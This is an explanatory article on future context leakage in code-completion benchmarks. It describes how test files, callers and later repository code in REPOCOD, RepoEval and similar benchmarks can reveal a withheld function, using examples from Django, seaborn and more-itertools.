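# Future context leakage in code-completion benchmarks: how test files and calling code reveal a withheld function

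## How benchmarks withhold a function and score its replacement

A code-completion benchmark is a set of programming tasks with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. The model receives unfinished code and writes the missing part, and a script scores the result. Early benchmarks such as HumanEval consist of short, self-contained exercises, but real code is rarely self-contained. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count across 500 software projects in which only 27% of functions used nothing else from their own project. From 2023 on, several groups therefore built tasks from whole projects. They remove a piece of finished software, often one function, and have a model rewrite it with access to the rest of the project.

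However, developers wrote most of the remaining code when the function already existed. That code includes calls to the function and tests that check what it returns, and both can reveal to a model what the missing lines did. This is future context leakage, and it starts with how people build the tasks.

### One task, step by step

A repository is the directory that holds a software project, including its source files, its tests and usually a record of every change. A function is a named block of code that takes inputs and uses them to perform a task. Its first line, the signature, gives its name and inputs. In Python, the developer can add a docstring after the signature to describe the function in ordinary language. The body follows and contains the code that performs the task.

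Liang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark, REPOCOD, with the function `partitions` from more-itertools, a Python library for working with sequences. The function produces every way of cutting a sequence into consecutive pieces. For example, "abc" can stay whole or become "a" and "bc". To create tasks from functions like this one, they first chose open-source projects with at least 70% Python code and at least 2,000 stars (bookmarks from users of the hosting site GitHub). They then took a snapshot of each project, which is a copy of it as it stood on a given date, in this case in October 2024.

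Next they needed functions whose replacements a machine could grade, so they used unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. In more-itertools, `test_duplicates` runs `partitions` on the list [1, 1, 1] and checks the output against a list the developers wrote. Liang and colleagues collected every test in each repository and identified the functions it calls by parsing the test's code and by tracing the program while the test ran. Tracing also catches functions that a test reaches only through other functions. They kept as target functions those with more than ten lines of docstring and at least two lines of body.

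A large project can have tens of thousands of tests, most of them irrelevant to any one target function. To find the relevant ones, Liang and colleagues replaced the target with code that deliberately fails, reran all the tests, and noted which ones had passed before but now failed. This cut the average number of tests per task from 17,974 to 313.5, and the total running time from 216.9 hours to 22.6.

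Then they delete the target function's body. They keep the signature and docstring as the task description, save the developers' original code as the reference solution, and leave the rest of the snapshot unchanged.

REPOCOD's repositories average 2,610 files and 290,110 lines, too much for most models to read at once, so a retriever selects context from the repository to include in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The retriever searches all the function definitions in the repository, using the target's signature and docstring as its query. For `partitions`, the example prompt contains `set_partitions`, from the same file, and `partition`, from `recipes.py`. Code from other files, such as `partition`, is called cross-file context. In another setting, the model receives the target's whole file except for the target's body.

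A function that the target calls is a callee of the target. A function that calls the target is a caller, and the place where it does so is a call site. For example, `test_duplicates` is a caller of `partitions`. Liang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they gave the model the functions that the reference solution calls. They labelled this experiment unrealistic because a developer cannot know those exact dependencies beforehand. They ran no matching experiment for callers.

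Finally, the model writes the function, and a script inserts it into the repository and runs the relevant tests. In the example, the model writes a short recursive function that finds every partition, starting with the one that cuts the sequence into single elements. `test_order` fails with a message that two lists differ, so the partitions are presumably right but in the wrong order. The task still counts as failed because an answer has to pass every relevant test.

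Pass@1 is the share of tasks in which the model's first answer passes. Liang and colleagues take one answer per task, so their pass@1 is the number of solved tasks divided by 980. Others draw several answers per task to reduce the role of chance. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) draw ten per problem on a set of self-contained exercises. If $c$ of $n$ answers pass, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ would pass is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is $c/n$ for $k = 1$.

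### A small benchmark and a large one

REPOCOD followed a pattern set by RepoEval, a benchmark introduced in *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). RepoEval's repositories had to be created after 1 January 2022 and have more than 100 stars, more than 80% Python files and explicit unit tests. The date requirement was meant to prevent training contamination, in which a benchmark's answers appear in a model's training data. The models tested had training data only up to 2021.

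Because running tests is slow, Zhang and colleagues drew the function-body tasks from six small repositories that are easy to install, each with between 14 and 66 Python files. They selected functions that unit tests cover and whose bodies run from 3 to 30 lines, which gave 373 tasks. Of these, 146 come from one repository, tracr, which appeared on GitHub on 1 December 2022. The snapshot dates from January 2023, when tracr had been public for at most two months.

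RepoEval's retriever searches pieces of files instead of whole functions. It slides a 50-line window over each file, ten lines at a time, and uses the code just before the gap as the query. It puts up to ten of the best matches into the prompt before the unfinished code, each with its file path. In the method the paper is named after, the model's first draft becomes part of a second query, and the cycle can repeat. One sample prompt in the paper includes a fragment of `tests/test_pipelines_common.py`, so the search evidently covers test files. As in REPOCOD, completions are scored with the repository's own unit tests and get no credit for passing only some of them.

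RepoEval and REPOCOD differ mainly in scale. Liang and colleagues count an average of 84.1 tokens (words or word fragments) per reference solution in RepoEval and 331.6 in REPOCOD. REPOCOD has 980 tasks from 11 well-known projects, including flask, sympy, astropy and scikit-learn, which alone supplies 314. In 498 of the tasks, the reference solution calls something defined in another file.

### Why the target always has users

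Both benchmarks grade with tests that the project's developers had already written. Nobody can score a replacement for a function that no test runs, so the builders choose targets only from functions that the tests cover.

Because every task has a test that runs the target, the snapshot always contains code that uses the missing function. Either the test calls the target directly, or it calls other code that eventually does. Deleting the target's body leaves that calling code in place.

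REPOCOD reports 313.5 relevant tests per target, which gives some idea of how much code can use a target, since each of those tests breaks when the target breaks. The figure probably overstates the number of distinct call sites, because many tests run the same few lines on different inputs and many reach the target only indirectly. Code can also use the function without naming it. Liang and colleagues note that a test may start a separate process that invokes the function, and Python operators can call functions implicitly. The selection rule guarantees that code using the target exists, but how easy that code is to find and how much it reveals vary from task to task.

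Benchmark builders can write new tests so that a function qualifies without a developer's test. RepoExec, a set of 355 Python tasks described in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026), has automatically generated test suites. But any callers the function had in the project are still in the snapshot.

### Benchmarks that withhold a line

Two other well-known benchmarks from 2023 do not use tests for scoring. In *CROSSCODEEVAL*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) withhold the rest of a single statement in Python, Java, TypeScript or C#. To find statements that depend on other files, they replaced everything a file imports from its own project with empty classes, then ran a checker that reports undefined names. Any name it reported had to come from another file. They placed the cursor at a random point before that name on the same line, and the model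 has to complete the statement from there. In one example, a developer is writing a test for a class named `CaseConverter`. A model that sees only the current file guesses a method called `convert_camel_to_snake`, but with the class definition in the prompt it correctly writes `camel_to_snake`.

Ding and colleagues guarded against some giveaways. When a name appeared several times in a file, they kept only the first occurrence, because earlier calls would show the model the answer. They dropped any example whose answer appeared word for word in another file, and also removed examples that a small model could complete from the current file alone.

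*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) withholds the next line of a Python or Java file. Its cross-file context consists of the definitions the file imports, followed by up to 30 preceding lines of the file itself. This context therefore leaves out any code that uses the file.

CrossCodeEval and RepoBench's cross-file tasks differ from the function-body benchmarks mainly in that the withheld text uses something defined elsewhere, and the model lacks that definition. A developer typing that line would normally have had the definition. The snapshot can still contain later code, but no selection rule requires any code to depend on the withheld line.

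Both benchmarks score by comparing text. Exact match gives credit only for an identical answer. Edit similarity gives partial credit. For an answer $\hat{Y}$ and a reference $Y$, it equals $1 - \mathrm{Lev}(\hat{Y}, Y)/\max(|\hat{Y}|, |Y|)$, where Lev counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) defend comparing text for single lines because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. But edit similarity can misjudge even single lines. In a RepoBench example from Liang and colleagues, an answer that works identically to the reference and differs only in the name of a loop variable gets 85 out of 100, while an answer that fails because it contains a wrong number gets 98. The problem would be much worse for whole functions, so builders of function-body benchmarks run tests instead, even though this takes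 more work and restricts them to functions that already have users.

| Benchmark | What the model must write | Tasks | Repositories | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval (function bodies) | a body of 3 to 30 lines | 373 | 6 | the repository's unit tests |
| REPOCOD | a whole function | 980 | 11 | relevant unit tests, 313.5 on average |
| CrossCodeEval | the rest of a statement | 9,928 | 1,002 | exact match, edit similarity |
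| RepoBench (completion task) | the next line | 24,000 or 36,000 per language, by prompt length | 1,669 | exact match, edit similarity |

RepoEval also has 1,600 tasks that withhold a line of code and 1,600 that withhold a call to one of the project's own functions or classes. It draws both sets from eight other repositories and scores them by comparing the text of the completion with the original.

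### Who still uses them

Papers from 2026 still report results on these benchmarks. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues tested their method, CARET, on CrossCodeEval and on RepoEval's line and call tasks. CARET has a model write ten candidates for the missing line and, when they disagree, favours those that make the code *after* the gap more probable. In one task most candidates read `get_by_id(1)`, but CARET chooses the right answer, `get_by_id(order1.id)`, because the code after the gap mentions `order1.id`. Every task in these benchmarks includes code after the gap, and Wang and colleagues treat it as ordinary input. They also briefly tried RepoEval's function bodies, found that the ten candidates almost never agreed, and limited their claims to lines and calls. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) also uses RepoEval's line and call tasks and CrossCodeEval.

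Yu and colleagues ran their coding agent on 455 function bodies, made up of RepoEval's original 373 and 82 from two further repositories. The agent explores the repository itself, using tools to list directories, read files and search for text, so it doesn't need a retriever to choose its context. Yu and colleagues hid the repository's original tests from the agent and used them only for scoring.

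Not every evaluation takes that precaution. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CoderEval (230 Python tasks) and DevEval (1,825), which also withhold functions and score by tests. They noticed that the released code of an earlier method, RepoScope, left the target's test suite in the repository it searched, and warned that this could inflate its results. In their own comparison, they blocked test files for every method. Two papers can therefore report pass@1 on the same benchmark even though their models had access to quite different context. *MRCoder* (2026) uses the same two benchmarks, and *PolyCodeEval* (2026) introduces a new one with 2,324 function-level tasks in several languages.

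Some recent work openly relies on calling code. *In Line with Context* (2026) places the unfinished function in its call graph, the map of which functions call which, and shows the model both the function's callers and the functions it calls. The callers are available only because someone has already written code that uses the function.

The design is now also used to train models. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) includes practice tasks for coding agents that replace a function's body with a "TODO" comment and keep its signature and docstring. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) describes larger tasks that blank out the bodies of functions recorded during test runs and keep their signatures. Removing several connected functions at once can remove some of the callers between a test and a target, but the selection still starts from the functions a test runs.

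## What future context leakage is and what it is not

A snapshot usually contains code that is newer than the target function, and researchers differ on which of that code counts as leakage. Some judge by its position in the target's file, some by its date, and some by whether it refers to the target, so a benchmark that passes one of these tests can fail another.

### How the term developed

The concern predates language models that write code. *Evaluating the evaluations of code recommender systems* (2016) examined tools that suggest a programmer's next method call. Researchers mostly tested such tools on artificial queries taken from released code. The study compared these with 7,157 real queries from 6,189 detailed histories of programmers at work in their editors. In real use, the code around a query keeps changing. These changes had a major effect on prediction quality, and the artificial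 tests rarely reproduced them.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the same problem for language models in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation* and called it future context leakage. They also built HumanEvo, a benchmark of 200 Python and 200 Java functions. They credit RepoCoder with a first step because it treats everything after the target in the same file as "future code". Zhang and colleagues do not use that phrase in the RepoCoder paper and mention only "excluded content of the target file".

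Code's position in a file is a poor guide to its age. Developers insert new functions between old ones, so the code below a function may be older than it, and newer code may be in any other file. Zheng and colleagues object that the same-file rule does not fully reflect real development and removes context that the developer had. Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rule covers little of the code that helps a model. In line- and call-completion tasks that a model solved only with retrieved code, about 4% of the retrieved fragments came from the target's own file, and more than 80% came from files that share some imports with it. Zhang and colleagues did not record which fragments were newer than the target.

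Later work has mostly dropped the same-file rule. Wang and colleagues justify using the code after the gap by saying that completing code in the middle of a file is the common case in these benchmarks. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model the code on both sides of the target.

HumanEvo defines future context by date. Zheng and colleagues say that a developer writing a function can consult the whole repository up to the commit (a saved set of changes) before the one that adds the function. Anything added after that point is future context, regardless of what it does or which file it is in.

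Ma and colleagues take the term from Zheng and colleagues but use it more narrowly. They focus mainly on test files and callers that still refer to the target function after a benchmark has deleted it. In their example, the benchmark deletes a function called `save` from one file, but a second file still imports and calls it. They argue that such code would not exist before the function does. This is usually true, but developers sometimes write tests or callers first.

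### The Django example

Zheng and colleagues illustrate leakage with two functions from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django lets developers define new kinds of comparison, called lookups, for database queries. In an example from its documentation, a developer registers an absolute-value lookup for integer fields, after which a query can find every record whose value is 27 or −27.

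The target is `register_lookup`, which adds a lookup to a whole class of fields. Zheng and colleagues date it to 23 January 2019. The snapshot also contains `register_instance_lookup`, which adds a lookup to a single field. Django's commit history dates that function to 2 September 2022.

The two functions take nearly the same inputs, and both begin by checking whether the caller supplied a name for the lookup. If not, the later function takes the name from the lookup itself. A retriever that searches the snapshot for code resembling the target will therefore tend to pick the later function, so the prompt for completing `register_lookup` will contain a near-copy of it. In Zheng and colleagues' illustration, the model writes the correct code because it has seen the later function, which is code from 2022 that the developer who committed the target in 2019 could not have consulted.

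In this case, the later function resembles the target but neither calls nor tests it. It counts as leakage under HumanEvo's definition, but it is not one of the cases Ma and colleagues are mainly concerned with.

### A definition

Zhang and colleagues write retrieval-based completion as $\hat{Y} = \mathcal{M}(C_{ret}, X)$. A model $\mathcal{M}$ reads the unfinished code $X$ and some retrieved fragments $C_{ret}$, and produces a prediction $\hat{Y}$. The fragments come from $C_{repo}$, which is the whole repository cut into pieces. Time plays no part in this formula. A definition of leakage has to add it:

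- $Y$ is the target function as its developers wrote it.
- $X$ is the prompt before anyone adds repository code to it, usually the signature and docstring. (Zhang and colleagues' $X$ also includes code from the target's file. Here that code belongs to one of the next two items, depending on its age.)
- $R_t$ is the repository at time $t$, just before the developers wrote $Y$.
- $L$ is the later code: everything in the snapshot that is absent from $R_t$, apart from $Y$ itself.

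$L$ leaks when it is informative about $Y$ to a reader who already has $X$ and $R_t$. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(Y; L \mid X, R_t) = H(Y \mid X, R_t) - H(Y \mid X, R_t, L) > 0,$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. The first term on the right is the uncertainty of someone who has the prompt and the old repository. The second is what remains once that person has read the later code too. If reading $L$ changes nothing, the difference is zero.

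Nobody can compute these quantities for a real repository, but a benchmark can approximate them by measuring whether a model passes the tests more often with $L$ than without it. Passing is also the better criterion, because any function that behaves correctly passes, even if its text differs from the original.

Later code is therefore a leak only if it reaches the model and helps it. Later code may be irrelevant or even harmful. When Zhang and colleagues examined completions that their method got right in one round and wrong in the next, they traced most of the failures to misleading retrieved code, such as a call to the right function with parameters that did not fit. If the retriever never selects any of $L$, the snapshot contains future context but the score is unaffected.

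### References and similar code

Informative later code either refers to the target function or resembles it. References include tests, callers, import lines and documentation that mentions the function. Similar code, such as `register_instance_lookup`, does a related job in a related way without mentioning the target.

References to the withheld function show what other code passes to it and what that code expects back. Similar code suggests how the function might be implemented. Zhang and colleagues made much the same division when they noticed that the most helpful retrieved fragments usually contained either statements resembling the withheld code or example uses of the function that the withheld code calls. They did not separate old fragments from new ones.

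The date matters more for code that resembles the target than for code that calls it. If a Django developer had written `register_instance_lookup` in 2018, the author of the 2019 function could have copied from it, so it would be fair to give it to a model. A call to the target is suspect whatever its date, because there is normally nothing to call until the target exists.

The two kinds also differ in how often they occur. Every task graded by developers' tests comes with code that uses the target, whereas the amount of similar code depends on how repetitive the project is. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieval helped most in diffusers, the repository with the largest share of duplicated lines, and less in two repositories with little duplication, although the benefit only roughly tracked duplication.

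A benchmark builder can find most references by searching for the target's name, but searching for `register_lookup` and deleting every call to it would leave `register_instance_lookup` in place. Restoring the repository to its January 2019 state would remove `register_instance_lookup` and any references added since then. Some code belongs to both kinds, such as a later function that calls the target in one branch and repeats part of its logic in another.

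### Training contamination and copied answers

Future context leakage happens during the test, when the prompt reveals information about the answer. Papers on code completion often use "data leakage" to mean a separate problem, training contamination, in which a model trains on the answer before the test.

Conference slides by Zheng, Lin and colleagues (a different Zheng) cite a clear case of contamination that OpenAI reported. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was given only the identifier of a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, and reproduced both the task's text and the developers' own solution. The prompt contained no repository code, so the answer can only have come from training. Leakage, by contrast, comes from later code in the prompt, which can help a model even when the project is private, new and absent from its training data.

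Precautions against contamination do little about future context leakage, and the reverse is also true. RepoEval selects repositories by creation date to guard against contamination, but its snapshots date from January 2023. One of its repositories, imagen, appeared on GitHub in May 2022, so a function from its first weeks could have seven months of later code around it. Restoring an old version of a repository removes the later code, but a model may still have memorised a function written in 2019.

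*aiXcoder-7B-v2* (2025) describes three measures against data leakage and lists repository versions as a separate threat to its results, noting that developers wrote the true code against an earlier version. It says the context should be only "slightly different", but the Django example suggests that even one added function can matter a great deal.

A third problem is leaving a copy of the answer in the prompt. If a benchmark's script fails to delete the target's body, for example, the model can copy it. This is a failure to withhold $Y$, which is not part of $L$. Ma and colleagues make this distinction in an experiment where an agent reads the true function and its callers to choose helpful context for another model. They filter out any passage that copies or paraphrases the function but keep the callers. CrossCodeEval's rule against answers that appear word for word in another file likewise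 excludes copies but allows other informative code.

Copies that developers made themselves are classified by age, like other code. A duplicate older than the target belongs to $R_t$ because it was available to the target's author, while one pasted in later belongs to $L$ as the extreme case of similar code.

### Context that has gone missing

Projects lose code as well as gain it. If $D$ stands for code that developers deleted after time $t$, the full snapshot $S$ is

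$$S = (R_t \setminus D) \cup L \cup Y.$$

It is the old repository without the deleted code $D$, plus the later code $L$ and the target. Leakage comes from $L$. The loss of $D$ causes the opposite error, which Zheng and colleagues call "useful context missing", where the model lacks something that the developer could read.

Their example again comes from Django. The target is a function named `Migration`, which they date to 7 January 2015. It builds and returns a class, also called `Migration`, that describes a database table. The repository already had a class of that name, with fields such as `app` and `name`, which the developer deleted after adding the function. Anyone writing the function at the time could have started from the old class, but a model working from the latest snapshot has to guess the fields.

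Missing context lowers scores, so it can hide part of the effect of leakage. To look for missing context, Zheng and colleagues counted the tasks that a model solved with the earlier repository but failed with the latest one. Each of the seven models had between zero and seven such tasks out of 200 in Python, and between three and ten out of 200 in Java. Zheng and colleagues attribute these mainly to missing context, though some may be due to chance, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In both languages, every model had more tasks that it failed with the earlier repository but solved with the latest one.

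Retrieval can also supply code that is too old. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studies stale context, meaning code that no longer matches the current repository. Stale code is older than $R_t$, so it is not leakage under this definition.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a single commit adds a target function and a small helper that it calls. The helper is absent from the previous commit, so a rule based on commits puts it in $L$. But the developer may have written the helper first and had it on screen while writing the target. Under the definition, the helper is a leak only if it came after the target, and Git, the usual system for recording changes, doesn't store the order of edits within a commit. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which builds 2,185 completion tasks from the change history of software written in Pharo, gives the model other methods from the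 same change in random order because their real order is unknown. Editor recordings like those in the 2016 study could show the order. Without them, a benchmark builder has to risk either leaking the helper or withholding something the developer had.

A later caller is future context, but it does not leak if it adds nothing to the docstring. For example, if the docstring of `save` already explains that the function writes its input to disk, a later line reading `save(y)` reveals nothing more. The same line could leak if the docstring were vaguer. HumanEvo has a brief and a detailed docstring for each task. For one function from the astronomy library astropy, the brief version reads "Find the corresponding non-flat class." The detailed version adds that the function raises an error if it finds more than one such class at the same level. A later test for that error would give a model new information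 if the prompt used the brief docstring, but little if it used the detailed one. Counting callers and tests is therefore a poor measure of leakage unless it accounts for what the prompt already explains.

The hardest case is a function that developers rewrote years after its first version, and `register_lookup` appears to be one. The Django 1.7.1 documentation file *custom-lookups.txt* already calls it, and the 1.7 series began in September 2014. A ticket filed against Django 1.9 also discusses it. The January 2019 date therefore probably marks a later edit.

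If $Y$ is the 2019 version, then $R_t$ includes more than four years of calls to the function, and these are legitimate context. $R_t$ also includes the function's previous body, which the developer would have had open while editing it. A benchmark that keeps the calls but deletes the body and asks for a new one recreates neither the situation in 2014 nor the one in 2019. When a model has to write a function from scratch, $t$ should be the moment the function first appeared, and every use added since then is future context. `register_instance_lookup` dates from 2022, so it is future context whether $t$ is in 2014 or 2019.

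## What callers and leftover references reveal

How much a caller or other leftover code reveals depends on what the model already has in the signature and docstring.

### The `save` example

Ma and colleagues set their `save` example in a toy project of two files. `target_file.py` defines `compute`, which doubles a number and adds one, and the target, `save`. In `caller_file.py`, a function named `run` applies `compute` to 42, prints the result `y` and saves it. After a benchmark deletes `save`, several traces remain:

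- The export list at the top of `target_file.py`, which names the functions it offers to other files, still includes "save".
- `caller_file.py` still imports `save`.
- `run` still contains a comment about saving to disk, the call `save(y)` and the line `print("saved")`.

The signature, `save(x)`, doesn't specify what `x` is, where it should go or what the function returns. The call shows that `x` can be a number and that `run` ignores any return value. According to the comment, `save` writes to disk. `target_file.py` also imports `json`, a module for reading and writing a common text format. `compute` doesn't use it, so `save` probably writes JSON. The file's name remains unknown because the call passes only the value.

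The export list and the import line add almost nothing for a model that has the signature, since the signature already includes the name `save`. They matter more for SpecAgent, Ma and colleagues' system, which explores a repository in the background and prepares context for each file before a developer starts the next function. SpecAgent has no signature to work from, so even a bare name is a strong hint about what the developer will write.

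A tool that parses the code can find and delete `save(y)`, but in Ma and colleagues' illustration, the comment, the print statement and the entry in the export list remain. Anyone reading `run` can tell that a step is missing and roughly what it did.

### Six calls to `color_palette`

Ma and colleagues also give a real example, a REPOCOD task from seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The target function, `color_palette`, returns a set of colours and has four optional inputs: `palette`, `n_colors`, `desat` (how much to mute the colours) and `as_cmap` (whether to return a colour map instead of a list). Its long docstring, in seaborn's *palettes.py*, lists the accepted kinds of palette. It also explains that the function returns the current colours if the caller names no palette, and repeats colours if the caller asks for more than the palette has.

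The calls are in seaborn's *axisgrid.py*, which draws grids of charts. Its method `_get_palette` picks a colour for each category in the data and calls the target in six places.

| Call | When it runs | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| `color_palette(n_colors=1)` | the data has no categories | the caller can omit the palette and ask for a single colour |
| `color_palette("husl", n_colors)` | there are more categories than current colours | the first input can be a name, and "husl" can supply many colours |
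| `color_palette(n_colors=n_colors)` | there are enough current colours | the function can return part of the current set |
| `color_palette(color_names, n_colors)` | the user supplied a dictionary of colours | the first input can be a list, and the caller unpacks dictionaries itself |
| `color_palette(palette, n_colors)` | the user supplied anything else | names and lists go through the same input |
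| `color_palette(colors, n_colors)` | after any of the previous four calls | the function accepts its own output |

Other methods in the file then pick colours from the result by position, so it has to behave like a list.

The docstring already covers most of this. The last call adds a little, because the docstring only implies that the function can read its own output. `_get_palette` also reveals a callee, because it fetches the current colours with `get_color_cycle`, the same helper that the real body of `color_palette` calls first when it receives no palette.

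The six calls reveal much less about how the function works inside. None of them uses `desat` or `as_cmap`, and all six specify the number of colours, so the default never appears. The real body handles nine cases of palette name, but only "husl" appears in these calls. One case rejects a palette called "jet" with the error message "No.", which nobody could guess from the callers or the docstring. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent could work out a complete implementation from such call sites, but these six calls are not enough to do that for this function.

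### Other traces

The rest of `palettes.py` reveals more about the target than the callers do. Removing the target leaves three imports unused: `cycle`, `desaturate` and `get_color_cycle`. The missing body uses them to repeat colours, mute them and fetch the current ones. Only the target calls `_parse_cubehelix_args`, a helper further down the file that turns text beginning with "ch:" into settings.

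One leftover table contradicts the docstring, which gives six colours as the default for named palettes. The palette "deep" has ten, and the real function returns all ten. It looks up the number in this table, `QUAL_PALETTE_SIZES`, and uses six only for names that are not in it. No other function in the file reads the table, so withholding the function leaves it unused. A model that follows the docstring will return six colours for "deep", but one that uses the table can return the correct ten.

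The table and the helper may have been written before the function, which would make them legitimate context, but a developer would normally add an import like `cycle` while writing the function that needs it.

Documentation can directly describe how a function works internally. The seaborn tutorial *Choosing color palettes* explains that `color_palette` passes some requests on to more specialised functions, such as `cubehelix_palette`, which none of the six calls shows. The tutorial also describes the return value as an object that wraps a list of colours, whereas the docstring mentions only a list. Comments are less detailed, but they can easily remain after the calls they explain are deleted. For example, deleting every call would leave the comment in `_get_palette` noting that the default is either the current palette or HUSL.

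Type annotations, which declare what kind of value a variable holds, can reveal an input or output type that the target's signature omits. If a caller stores the result in a variable annotated as a list of strings, the function presumably returns a list of strings.

Subclasses can also reveal a withheld method. A subclass is a specialised version of a class, and it can override a method by defining its own version. If a benchmark withheld the method that sets up a new `Grid` object in `axisgrid.py`, a model could still see the version in the subclass `PairGrid`, which sets `_tight_layout_rect` to four numbers and sets `_tight_layout_pad`. The withheld method sets both too, so the model could copy the names and the format, though the values differ.

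Code later in the target's file often processes what the target produces. In another seaborn task that Ma and colleagues reproduce, the target is the method `label`, which stores four settings named `formatter`, `like`, `base` and `unit`. The method `_get_formatter` appears shortly after it and takes inputs with the same four names in the same order. REPOCOD's prompt can include the code around the target, so the model may see this clue without any retrieval.

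### How much callers help

Several recent systems give callers to the model on purpose. *RepoScope* (2025) combines the target's callers with its predicted callees and similar code. In an example from *In Line with Context*, seeing the callers lets the model return the correct type, a list of strings. *ReCUBE* (2026) includes a tool that lists which files use the missing code and how often. Its sample output shows 9 calls to one method in ordinary files and 87 in test files.

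These systems combine callers with other context, so their scores don't measure the effect of callers alone. The same is true of *PolyCodeEval*, in which two models wrote more functions correctly when given related code from the project, including other functions and interfaces.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (a different Liu) measured the effect of callers separately in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026). They built CallerEval, a set of 263 Python functions that each have at least one real caller, not counting test functions. They also added callers to CoderEval's tasks. Each model received the function's signature alone or with one caller, a plain-language description, or both. The table gives pass@1 in percent for three of their models.

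| Benchmark | Model | Signature only | With caller | With description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | GPT-5.2-Codex | 23.3 | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| CoderEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.7 | 34.3 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| CoderEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 |
| CallerEval | GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.1 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 32.6 |
| CallerEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 21.0 |
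| CallerEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 4.0 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

For the two larger models, a caller raised pass@1 by about 4 to 8 points even when they already had the description. On CoderEval, the gain was larger without the description, presumably because callers and descriptions partly convey the same information. On CallerEval, GPT-5.2-Codex gained more from a caller with the description than without it, which Liu and colleagues do not explain. Their results for several small models contradict their conclusion that every model does worse without callers. The smallest Qwen model did worse on CallerEval with a caller, perhaps because the extra code interfered with its predictions.

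Both benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit of seeing a caller. Many CallerEval functions had no reusable tests, so Liu and colleagues wrote new ones based partly on what the callers require. Such tests favour a model that has seen a caller. The researchers kept CoderEval's original tests but found no caller for 66 of its 230 functions, so they made up a minimal call for each from its signature and the surrounding code.

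Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of a caller help. They used CallerGen, a small model they trained on pairs of functions and callers, and always included the description. On CallerEval, it solved 13.9% of tasks without a caller and 22.8% with a whole one. The caller's signature alone made no difference (14.0%). The line containing the call raised the score to 17.9%, and adding the lines that use the return value raised it to 19.1%. Unrelated code of the same length lowered the score to 11.9%, so a longer prompt does not explain the gain. Renaming variables and rewriting the caller without changing its meaning lowered the score by only about one point.

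The results on CoderEval are less clear. The call line alone scored 17.0%, barely above no caller (16.8%) and slightly below unrelated code (17.7%). A whole caller again helped much more, scoring 23.7%. CallerGen was trained on whole callers, so it may also have been worse at using fragments.

Additional callers helped less than the first. When CallerGen received every available caller instead of one, its score rose from 22.8% to 23.7% on CallerEval and from 23.7% to 25.6% on CoderEval. Versions trained on two or three callers at a time gained about five or six points on CoderEval from the extra callers. Still, a benchmark builder who deletes all but one of a function's callers may leave much of the leak.

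### When callers matter most

Callers are most useful when the docstring is vague or wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is `split_fd`, which handles file descriptors, the numbers an operating system uses to identify open files and connections. Its docstring says it splits a descriptor into "read and write ends", but it actually returns the descriptor's number together with the original object. The caller names the two results `fd` and `fileobj` and uses the first to register the connection, which makes the intended behaviour fairly clear. The types in the signature also suggest it. CallerGen wrote the correct function, but another model given the same caller followed the docstring and tried to separate a read end from a write end.

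Callers can also reveal project-specific conventions. Liu and colleagues imagine a function `fetch_user_config(uid)`, whose signature doesn't show what a user's configuration contains. A caller that builds a homepage looks up `language` and `features` in the result and shows a "BETA" banner if the features include `mock_mode`. A model can copy these names from the caller, but the caller doesn't show where the configuration is stored or which users should get `mock_mode`.

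A caller adds the least information when the function is self-contained and its docstring is complete. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a function from the data-analysis library pandas converts text such as "color:red" into pairs. Its docstring already includes a sample input and output. The caller appends the result to a list, which shows only that the result is also a list.

CallerGen correctly handled values containing a second colon, while another model did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the caller, but training contamination seems a more likely explanation, because nothing in the caller concerns colons and CallerGen's answer matches the original code line for line. Although Liu and colleagues kept the benchmark's repositories out of their own training data, they started from models that others had already trained on public code.

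REPOCOD requires long docstrings, so callers probably add less information there than in benchmarks with one-line descriptions. But a long docstring can still be wrong. For example, the one for `color_palette` misstates the default number of colours.

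## What test files reveal

Ordinary calling code shows a function's inputs but rarely its output, because the output exists only while the program is running. A test has to include the expected output, usually in an assertion, a line that fails if the function returns anything else. Function-body benchmarks usually use the same assertions for scoring, so a test in the prompt can show a model both an input it will be scored on and the correct output. Ma and colleagues warn that retrieval can return the same test cases a benchmark uses for evaluation.

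### The tests for `partitions`

In REPOCOD's `partitions` task, `test_duplicates` runs the function on [1, 1, 1]. A sequence of $n$ elements has $n-1$ places to cut, so it has $2^{n-1}$ partitions, which makes four here. The expected output is:

`[[[1, 1, 1]], [[1], [1, 1]], [[1, 1], [1]], [[1], [1], [1]]]`

This assertion shows that each piece is a list, even if it has only one element, and that the uncut sequence comes first and the single elements come last. Both middle partitions appear, so a function that dropped one of them as a repeat would fail. Copying `set_partitions`, the neighbouring function in REPOCOD's example prompt, would also fail. That function can group non-adjacent elements, so it would return a fifth result, with the first and third elements together.

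All three elements are equal, so a function that reversed the sequence before cutting it would also pass. An assertion on [3, 2, 1] would catch both this mistake and a function that sorted its input.

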